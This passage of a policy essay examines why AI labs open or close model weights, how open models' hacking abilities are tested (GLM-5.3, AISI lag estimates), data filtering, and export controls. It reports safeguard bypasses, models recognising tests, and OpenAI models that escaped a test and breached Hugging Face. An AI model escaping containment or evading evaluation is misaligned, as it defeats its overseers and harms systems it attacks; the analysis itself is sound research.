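Tully and colleagues at Menlo estimate that companies spent more on AI applications ($19 billion) than on access to models ($12.5 billion) in 2025, although some application companies will have passed part of their income on to model developers. Their totals exclude chips and much of the hosting business.

Nvidia's revenue is weaker evidence about who would profit from an open AGI. Its customers buy chips that last for years, often with money from investors and lenders who expect AI to earn more later. If that income doesn't arrive, chip sales could fall sharply. Nvidia also earned its revenue while most spending on models went to closed developers. Its results show that compute can be very profitable when the best models are closed, but not how much more the owners of compute would earn if those models were free.

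Data from Vercel's gateway is weak evidence that cheaper models increase the use of compute. In July 2026, as customers moved towards cheaper models, the average price per token fell by 13.6% and the number of tokens rose by 59%. Demand was already growing fast, so lower prices can't explain all of the increase.

The price of running a single open model over time would be a better test. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price. If other hosts had spare chips, they could run the same weights and undercut DeepSeek, so a lasting increase would suggest that compute was scarce. DeepSeek may also have been charging below cost before the increase.

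## Why laboratories have opened or closed their models

Companies chose to publish the open models that customers now use, and several of those companies have changed their minds at least once. Their choices are some of the best evidence on whether anyone would publish an AGI. A company's decisions about what to release or hold back are better evidence than the reasons it gives, because a company that earns money from a closed model may also sincerely believe the model is too dangerous to share.

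### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that encouraged its researchers to publish their work and promised to share any patents with the world. This openness also helped it recruit, according to *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023), a report from an investment firm. Google and Facebook could pay more, but OpenAI could let researchers share most of what they discovered.

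In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money for the compute that AGI would need. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year and $120 million over 2019 and 2020. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft, half of it as credit for Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI had already predicted in its 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing".

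OpenAI withheld more with each generation of its main models. In February 2019 it argued that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release all at once, but it published the full model that November. It offered GPT-3 in 2020 only through a programming interface. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it also kept the model's size, training data and methods secret, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, also cited safety and strong competition, and said GPT-4 had been hard to develop. Of the company's early policy of openness, he said, "Flat out, we were wrong", arguing that it makes no sense to open-source something as powerful as AGI.

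OpenAI's safety reason for secrecy predates GPT-4. Sutskever wrote in early 2016, when the company had no sales to protect, that it should become less open as AGI came closer. But GPT-4 was not an AGI, and competition better explains why OpenAI became so much more secretive in 2023.

OpenAI published weights again in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger closed model, so the free models probably took few sales from its best product. Chinese competition may have influenced the decision. Lambert and Brand (2026) find that Chinese open models overtook American ones in adoption that summer and then widened their lead.

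### Meta

In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company aimed to build general intelligence and open-source it responsibly. In an essay that July he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. His business reason was that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later he was more cautious. In a new essay he warned about the risks of superintelligence and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced (Fortune, 2025).

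Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Meta's open Llama models, which had received a middling reaction, though Zuckerberg promised open Muse models would follow. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later said Muse Spark was kept closed because it had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly biological ones, according to Telecom Live's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) judged the risks acceptable, but only for release in the company's own assistant, and partly because of safeguards around the model that a download would not include.

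Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in early August 2026 and promised five days later to publish the model's weights (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). That same day, it also released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Meta is therefore almost certainly the unnamed "major US lab" that Mozilla said had returned to open weights that summer.

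Meta released the promised weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two linked Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Seven other companies' platforms offered it from the first day. Meta gave it extra safety training and reported that it met the company's thresholds for release. The licence lets many developers use it for free but limits commercial use.

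Three days before, Meta had launched a more capable model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Customers can reach it only through Meta's programming interface and its coding product, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Meta has thus returned to open weights, but not for its best model. Zuckerberg has promised to release only "some open source models", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. An independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

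In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that superintelligence is dangerous when few people have it and safe when everyone does. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today.

But most of what he proposes does not require open weights. He describes a free assistant for billions of people and an auction for those who want more compute. Meta could provide both with a closed model, and it would still decide what the model may do. He also expects the police and the military to stay ahead of criminals because they will have more compute and, in some cases, more advanced models. The police and the military could have more advanced models only if somebody kept those models from the public.

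### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon

DeepSeek has been much more consistent. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company was working towards AGI and would not close its models. He argued that secrecy gives a developer only a temporary advantage, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. OpenAI had also used openness to recruit, but DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund and had less need to satisfy outside investors. It was still publishing the weights of its main models in 2026.

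Other Chinese start-ups have found ways to earn money from open models. Z.ai has reportedly reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, helped by a strong business installing its models on customers' own machines, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Its benchmark scores also affect its share price, which gives it a reason to release quickly. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it sold access to subscribers immediately and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. Such a delay, which Moonshot also used with Kimi K3.1 Pro, prevents competitors from hosting the model while interest in it is highest.

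Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but tends to keep the largest ones closed, including Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025. In mid-November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, which it claimed rivalled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and again did not release the weights, Bloomberg reported. A strong closed model gives customers a reason to use Alibaba's cloud, since any host can offer its open models.

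Amazon has moved toward open models. Its earlier Nova models were closed, but it published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model as of early December 2026. Amazon can profit from either kind of model because it rents out computers, designs its own AI chips, and sells access to the closed models of Anthropic, in which it is a major investor.

### Three explanations

One explanation for these decisions is that companies behind the frontier open their models to gain users, while leaders keep theirs closed to protect sales. A second is that companies open whatever complements their main business. A third is that they act on convictions about safety or freedom. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits.

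| Decision | Followers open, leaders close | Models as a complement | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closed GPT-4 | Fits | Fits: it had little else to sell | Fits (safety) |
| OpenAI opened gpt-oss | Fits: it kept its best model closed | Poor fit | Unclear |
| Meta opened Llama | Fits | Fits | Fits (freedom) |
| Meta closed Muse Spark | Poor fit: it was still catching up | Poor fit | Fits (safety) |
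| Meta opened Muse Spark Open but not Muse Wonder | Fits | Partly fits | Partly fits |
| DeepSeek opened its main models | Fits | Poor fit | Fits |
| Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max | Fits | Partly fits | Poor fit |
| Amazon opened Ergo | Fits | Fits | Unclear |

How a company's models compare with its competitors' explains the most cases. In Mozilla's ranking for 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. A company that trails the leaders has few sales to lose by publishing its models, and the Chinese developers' gains in adoption suggest that publishing can win it many users. But this explains decisions about individual models better than it explains whole companies, since OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba have each published some models while keeping better ones closed.

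The explanation that laboratories open their models when they are followers doesn't account for Muse Spark. It will face a harder test if Chinese start-ups reach the frontier. GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks, and Z.ai still planned to publish it. According to Interconnects, OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better unreleased models, so Z.ai may still have been a follower at the time.

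The complement explanation is better at predicting which companies will support openness than when they will do so. In July 2026 Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter in favour of open weights. Nvidia, which sells chips, hosted it too. Patience interprets Meta's return to open weights as a way of getting its AI onto hardware that it does not control. But Meta changed its policy twice while remaining an advertising company. It has also begun to sell access to its models, which Zuckerberg said in 2024 was not its business, and this gives it a new reason to keep the best ones closed. DeepSeek has no other large business that its free models would obviously help.

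Conviction is the hardest explanation to test, because a company can usually find a principle that matches its interests. The most convincing evidence is a decision that costs the company money. DeepSeek's policy probably does, since other hosts sell its models without paying for the training. Meta said it closed Muse Spark for safety reasons, which is plausible, but it published a version of the model six months later. The extra safety training may have dealt with the danger, although users can remove such training by fine-tuning. Meta may also have decided that competing with China mattered more. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that when Zuckerberg announced the change, he called for fewer American barriers to open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones.

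These cases suggest that the first company to build an AGI would probably not publish it straight away, because as the leader it would have more to lose than any company has had so far. An open AGI would more likely come from a follower that caught up some months later, or from a leader that had already built something better. In either case, the open AGI would no longer be at the frontier.

These cases also make it harder to believe a company that promises to publish its finished AGI, even though such a promise could make a race safer. OpenAI and Meta both said early on that they intended to be open, then narrowed those plans as their models improved. DeepSeek has kept its promise for longer, but it has not yet had to do so while clearly in the lead.

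### Who could pay if companies stopped

If companies stopped publishing strong models, somebody else would have to train them, which would mean matching very large frontier training runs. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, a gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 AI chips. Meta has not published how much of the centre it used for training.

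Switzerland has one of the most complete public projects. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre trained a model called Apertus on public machines and released the weights, data and training code in 2025. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took around six million chip-hours on up to 4,096 chips. A data centre with 500,000 chips could supply that many chip-hours in half a day.

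Apertus would have needed more than extra compute to reach the frontier. DeepSeek reported using only 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024, and V3 was considerably more capable. Part of the difference came from DeepSeek's more efficient design and experience. The Swiss team also limited itself to data it could use openly, and left out websites whose owners had objected. A public project that wants to publish everything may therefore have to accept a weaker model for the same money.

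The AI Alliance's Project Tapestry would pool the machines of many institutions. If 100 institutions each contributed as many chips as the Swiss project used, they would have about 410,000 chips, close to the number in the gigawatt data centre. They would lose some of that capacity to slow connections and coordination. The AI Alliance has not reported a run near this scale.

Other projects hope to use much smaller machines. Ordinary training is hard to spread over the internet because each layer of a model depends on error signals from later layers, so the machines must constantly exchange data. One solution is to give each participant a copy of the whole model and combine the copies only occasionally. The INTELLECT-1 project did this in 2024, using up to 112 chips on three continents to train a 10-billion-parameter model. But each participant still needed hardware that could hold the full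 model.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, propose dividing a model into blocks and training each one to recover the right answer from a version with a different amount of random noise added. This lets a machine train one block without waiting for the others. A coordinator averages the updates to each block, and the finished model runs the blocks in sequence to remove the noise step by step.

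They tested this on a small model that predicts text from Wikipedia one byte at a time. It reached a perplexity of 3.89, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.89 equally likely bytes. A conventional model trained on the same task reached about 3.74. The machine needed 0.2 gigabytes of memory for a part of the training state that would have needed 100 gigabytes for the full set of blocks.

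That result came from a single chip. In simulations of a slow network, perplexity was almost normal when 86% of updates arrived on time (6.77 against 6.76 in a shorter run), but it rose to 9.87 when only 22% did. A run on three real machines over the public internet reached a perplexity of about 6.1. These results make the method worth pursuing, but the model was far too small to show whether it would work for an AGI.

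| Project | Largest run described here | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | Frontier model of undisclosed size | Up to about 500,000, if Meta used a full gigawatt |
| Apertus | 70 billion parameters | Up to 4,096 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters | Up to 112 |
| BlockTrain | Small test model | Six in one machine, or three machines over the internet |
| Project Tapestry | First results only | No frontier-scale run reported |

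Even if the method worked perfectly, volunteers would need about five million computers running day and night to match 500,000 current data-centre chips, because a good gaming computer has perhaps a tenth of the training speed of one such chip. At half a kilowatt each, the computers would use 2.5 gigawatts, more than twice as much power as the data centre. Volunteers could more realistically help to adapt a model that somebody else had trained.

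Large states are the most plausible replacement for companies as funders of open models. The United States, China or the European Union could afford a training run that costs a few billion dollars. According to Mozilla, the EU, Canada and India already put public money into open AI. The European Commission also announced a broad package of technological sovereignty policies in June 2026. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends judging European projects by whether people choose to use them and are satisfied with them, which would discourage governments from funding models mainly for prestige.

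A government that could pay for an AGI might keep the weights secret for military and economic reasons, much as a leading company has commercial reasons to do so. A consortium of smaller countries would have a better reason to publish them, because no member would want another to control the only copy. But the members would first have to agree on how to share the cost, which few of them could pay alone.

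## Tests of how openly released models can be misused

Before publishing an AGI's weights, its developer would have to estimate how much harm strangers could do with them, because nobody can take the weights back after release. Developers and governments have begun to make such estimates for today's models, mostly for hacking, where results are easy to score.

### Marginal risk

A published model can help someone commit a crime without making the crime more likely, because the criminal might have found the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the expected harm if a developer releases a model, minus the expected harm if it doesn't. To measure it, a tester has to compare

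- the open model without its safeguards, since a determined user can remove them
- the tools people already have, including search engines and earlier open models
- closed models as the public gets them, with their safeguards working.

Testers often compare a new open model with a closed model whose safeguards they have switched off, which can hide the risk that the release adds. Suppose a novice attempting some harmful task succeeds 2% of the time with existing tools, 3% with a closed model that usually refuses to help, and 10% with the new open model. The release adds 7 percentage points. With the safeguards switched off in a laboratory, the closed model might score 12%, and a developer who used that figure would wrongly conclude that the release added nothing.

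However, safeguards on closed models matter only to the extent that they stop misuse. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The two models flagged ten violations of their usage rules in more than 1,000 sessions, but he still got the help he wanted. Uren argues that nobody can tell authorised security work from crime without knowing what the user intends. If so, closed models already give criminals a good deal of help with ordinary hacking, and an open model of similar ability gives them less extra help than it seems to.

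Test scores also don't measure the privacy a user gains by running an open model on their own machine. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open models run on private machines could help criminals with many parts of their business at once. A criminal who wants to avoid leaving records with the developer of a closed model might prefer an open model that is somewhat worse at the task.

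The baseline also changes as other developers release models. If another laboratory would have published an equally good model four months later, the release adds about four months of harm. But every developer can make the same argument, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each one looks acceptable. In the invented example, ten releases that each added one percentage point would take the novice from 2% to 12%. Tse and colleagues also observe that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

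### The case of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the open model whose hacking ability outsiders have examined most closely. Z.ai made it by further training GLM-5.2, its predecessor, partly on practice at finding security flaws. When the company announced the model in mid-August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. During that time, selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Z.ai admitted that once it released the weights, it could not control how people changed or used the model.

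The delay also kept rival hosts from offering the model, so it is hard to know how much of it was caution.

Z.ai published its own scores on two tests. CyberGym measures whether a model can find and confirm software flaws, and ExploitBench measures how far it gets in building an exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 84.5% | 54.4% |
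| GLM-5.2 (open) | – | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | – | 32.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 83.6% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that in a timed test it completed 105 exploit-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while the closed model Mythos 5 gained more from the extra time, going from 181 to 247.

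According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai set out to train a model that finds flaws and unintentionally doubled its score for exploiting them. Defenders need the ability to find flaws more than the ability to exploit them. But if training a model in the first also improves the second, a developer can't simply train a model for defence and publish it.

On 17 September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government body that tests AI models, published its own assessment, which rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Two months earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had found GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then five months old, and had called GLM-5.2's safeguards and security mixed.

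Anthropic's report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), followed on 29 September. It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected defenders because of its skill at hacking. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance alone could explain. Simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but the same methods failed against the safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, but that defenders could also benefit from the model.

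The comparison of 50 with 56 is good evidence of how capable GLM-5.3 is, but it doesn't measure marginal risk, because ordinary criminals never had Mythos Preview. They had closed models with safeguards and earlier open models such as Kimi K3. In July, American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never reached the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on 20 tasks on average. GLM-5.3 therefore looks like a large step beyond what was freely available in July.

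Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and customers or governments who see open models as dangerous are likely to favour companies like Anthropic. It also ran the comparison, which included its own models. But other testers agree about GLM-5.3's capability. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the strongest result Irregular had found for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

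A test by the nonprofit SaferAI also gives some outside support on safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks in the test. The claim that Claude's safeguards held comes only from Anthropic, and Uren's hacker had little trouble with an older Claude model.

### Lambert's reply

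On 6 October Nathan Lambert responded on Interconnects to the warnings. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new kind of danger. He wrote that people who warned of crippling attacks had made a falsifiable prediction, and that so far it was turning out to be wrong.

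Suppose criminals used GLM-5.3 for serious attacks at random times, and investigators publicly traced one attack in ten to the model. If there were one attack a month on average, the chance of seeing no attributed attack in forty days would be about 88%. With one a day, it would be about 2%. Forty days without an attributed attack is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks but almost no evidence against occasional ones. The evidence is weaker if investigators trace a smaller share. If they traced one attack in a hundred, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no attributed attack even with one attack a day.

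The share may well be low. A model running on a criminal's own computer leaves no records with a developer, and the stolen data or broken server usually looks the same whichever model the criminal used. Victims often discover an intrusion late and may keep quiet about it.

Attackers may also have had little use for the new ability so far. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, writes that criminals use AI to improve fraudulent emails and carry out some attacks, but he has seen little evidence that they use it to discover new flaws. His best guess is that they still make enough money from flaws that are years old. If he is right, the risk from GLM-5.3 would appear later, as the old flaws ran out or the model became easier to use.

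Lambert partly revised his view within the month. In late October, developers disclosed so many critical flaws in popular software that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says he largely stands by what he wrote but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. The disclosures don't settle the argument, because defenders also use AI to find flaws and a disclosed flaw is usually on its way to being fixed. Actual break-ins don't settle it either. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) open with a long list of recent incidents, including a loss of $6.34 billion at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, without naming an AI model behind any of them.

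If investigators rarely learn which model an attacker used, it will be hard for Lambert's opponents to show that an open model caused an attack, or for Lambert to show that none did. Counting all attacks before and after the release would avoid the need to identify the model used in each one, but closed models were improving over the same months, so it would be hard to tell which kind of model caused a rise.

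A full account of marginal risk would also subtract the attacks that the open model prevents. Axios reported that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, because guardrails prevented leading American models from helping. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. Nobody has weighed such benefits against the harms in a single estimate.

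### The lag in hacking ability

If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before everyone has the same ability. How long this head start lasts depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, published its first estimate of this lag in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

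AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could manage to those that need ten years' experience. In the second, models attacked simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, from start to finish. One range has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The table adds two later measurements.

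| Measurement | Open model | Closed equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, separate tasks, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, 32-step range, July | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index, October | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the spring | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new ranges, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

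AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed. It doesn't seem to have narrowed much since July. Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months, which Barry gives in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is higher because it is measured differently. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October, whereas AISI counts from one model's release to the other's. GLM-5.3 was nearly two months old by October, so its lag would be four or five months by AISI's method.

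The lag was longer on the ranges than on the separate tasks. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes this as a sign that open models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. AISI is more cautious, because it had fewer ranges than tasks and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job.

AISI's results could understate or overstate the risk. Its testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so a skilled attacker might do better. But the July ranges had no human defenders or alarms, which would make real networks harder to attack. By December AISI had built ranges with stronger defences, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open model had reached the level of June's best closed models on these too. Neither Kimi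 K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed the hardest range.

The models also differed in cost. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

A five-month head start is useful only if defenders have access to the better models and act on what they find. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone has written a repair and users have installed it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, before users had received repairs that the developers had already made public. A large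 software company can probably shorten that wait, but a small hospital with old equipment may not install the repair for years, so a head start of a few months does little to protect it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Safeguards added at the end of training are easy to undo, so researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned, although the model might be able to learn it later.

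This kind of filtering worked well in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues on biological weapons. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, they first filtered the training data, using a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a small classifier model to judge whether each flagged document was dangerous. The filtered models scored about as well as the others on unrelated subjects but much worse on the dangerous ones. Their scores on the dangerous subjects stayed low through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had failed more than ten times sooner.

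Filtering training data may do less to prevent hacking than to prevent the development of biological weapons. Knowledge about biological weapons consists largely of specialised facts that appear in a limited number of documents, while hacking is closer to a skill and overlaps heavily with programming. A company that trains its model to write and repair software will also teach it most of what it needs to break software, whatever the company removes from the training data. GLM-5.3's unplanned gains in building exploits support this.

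Even the models filtered to remove dangerous biological knowledge could still use such information if someone supplied it, for example by connecting the model to a search tool. Tse and colleagues describe filtering as one of the most durable defences available but advise developers not to rely on it alone. They add that researchers don't yet know which training material leads to which abilities.

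### Testing for the worst case

A developer that can't rely on its safeguards has to know what its model could do if someone tried to misuse it. OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers acted as a well-funded attacker and trained the model to be as good as possible at hazardous biology and hacking. They then compared the result with other open and closed models.

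The altered model did worse in biology and hacking than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold in both fields. Compared with existing open models, it was at most slightly better at biology and not substantially better at hacking. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results.

This comes much closer to measuring marginal risk than an ordinary safety test, because it compares the model at its most dangerous with what people could already download. However, OpenAI chose the methods and the threshold, and it also wanted to release the model. In addition, an attacker in 2027 will be working with the same weights but better training methods and data than OpenAI's team had in 2025. The test is therefore best read as an estimate of what a strong team could have done at the time, which may be less than the true worst case.

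Worst-case testing also matters more for larger models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with and without its safeguards grows with the model's size. Tests of the safeguarded version would then become less informative with each generation.

### A framework for deciding what to release

Tse and colleagues have turned these ideas into a procedure. Their framework, published in November 2026, is joint work by Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in China. Developers using it judge four things together: the model's dangerous abilities after the worst plausible changes, who could realistically use them, the settings in which people will run the model, and how well society could absorb the harm. They then place the model in one of three zones.

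| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even from altered versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with added precautions | Release in stages or to approved users |
| Red | The model crosses a line set in advance for a dangerous field | Suspend the release |

A given ability should count as dangerous sooner in an open model than in a closed one, because the open model's developer can't rely on monitoring or bans to stop misuse. How much testing an open model gets should depend on how it compares with the best closed models. A model well behind them needs only light checks, while one ahead of them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring.

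In their framework, Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but it is less reassuring than they suggest. By their reasoning, the remaining risk of an open model depends largely on whether its safety training lasts, and Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3's was easy to bypass. Vetted partners had the model for two weeks before everyone else could download it, which is short compared with a lag of four to seven months. An independent body might have placed the model in the yellow zone and kept it there.

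The framework would not have prevented the release, because the developer makes the judgement and no one has to confirm it. Tse and colleagues accept that different people will reach different conclusions about the same model. Still, Z.ai, a leading open developer, has now agreed in writing that some models should stay closed, and critics can hold it to that when it announces its next model.

### From today's models to an AGI

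These tests all measure what a model can do, not how much harm followed. They also cover only a few skills, one at a time, and AISI warns against using its hacking results to draw conclusions about anything else. An AGI would help a criminal with every stage of a crime, including the parts that now require accomplices, and scores on separate tasks give little idea of how much difference that would make.

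OpenAI could judge gpt-oss against o3 because it already knew o3 fairly well. If the first AGI were released openly as soon as it was built, testers would have no stronger closed system to compare it with, and the lag between closed and open systems would be zero. If a follower instead published an AGI some months after a leader had built one, defenders might already have used the leader's AGI to fix security flaws in a great deal of software. This is probably the best scenario for an open AGI, and it requires the leader to share its system widely with defenders.

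Filtering training data would probably protect less against misuse of an AGI, because a system with an expert's command of biology might work out some of what its developer had removed, or find it by reading. Worst-case testing would also become less reliable, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Tse and colleagues note, and an AGI could presumably do so better. The tests described here all concern people misusing a model, so they would not detect an AGI that pursued its own aims after release, which is the possibility that worries Aguirre most.

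Hacking may also be the field where open release looks safest, because the same model can attack a program and help repair it, and a company can send the repair to millions of computers in a day. If an AGI helped someone create a new disease, other copies could help design a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of patients.

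## How governments and firms can control a model after release

A developer can't take back published weights, but anyone who downloads them still needs chips to run the model, and most people would have to rent those chips. Businesses also have to worry about contracts, regulators and lawsuits. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after release, but only at the right chokepoints.

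| Point of control | Who holds the power | Whom it reaches | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chip makers, and governments that license exports | Anyone who needs many chips | Smugglers, buyers of Chinese chips, users of small models |
| Cloud hosts | Hosting companies and their governments | People without their own hardware | Owners of hardware, customers of foreign hosts |
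| Download sites | Sites such as Hugging Face | Casual users | Anyone who can find another copy |
| Business use | Regulators and large customers | Companies with a reputation to protect | Criminals, individuals, foreign companies |
| Public procurement | Governments, as buyers | Public agencies and their suppliers | Companies that don't sell to the state |
| Liability | Lawmakers and courts | People and companies with assets | Anonymous users, people who can't pay |

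### Chips and data centres

The United States has the strongest position here because its export rules still apply to Nvidia's chips after a foreign buyer has them. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on 19 November 2026, extends those controls to rented chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

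The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of processing performance, roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so a company can't avoid it just by spreading the chips over several sites.

This rule applies according to where the customer has its headquarters, regardless of which model the customer runs. It could slow a Chinese laboratory that wants to train its next open model on rented American chips, but it would not stop a criminal in Europe from renting the same chips to run the laboratory's current model.

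Some buyers may also pass chips on illegally. On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to stop the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other entities in Southeast Asia from buying advanced chips without a licence. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A Just Security essay argues that export controls may buy time, but questions whether they can succeed when people on every continent are adapting open models.

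The November rule also deleted the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 for the most powerful closed models. The category never covered openly published models.

### Hosts and download sites

A host that runs a model for its customers can filter requests and ban abusers, much as a closed developer does. But customers who dislike the filters can switch to another host, possibly in another country.

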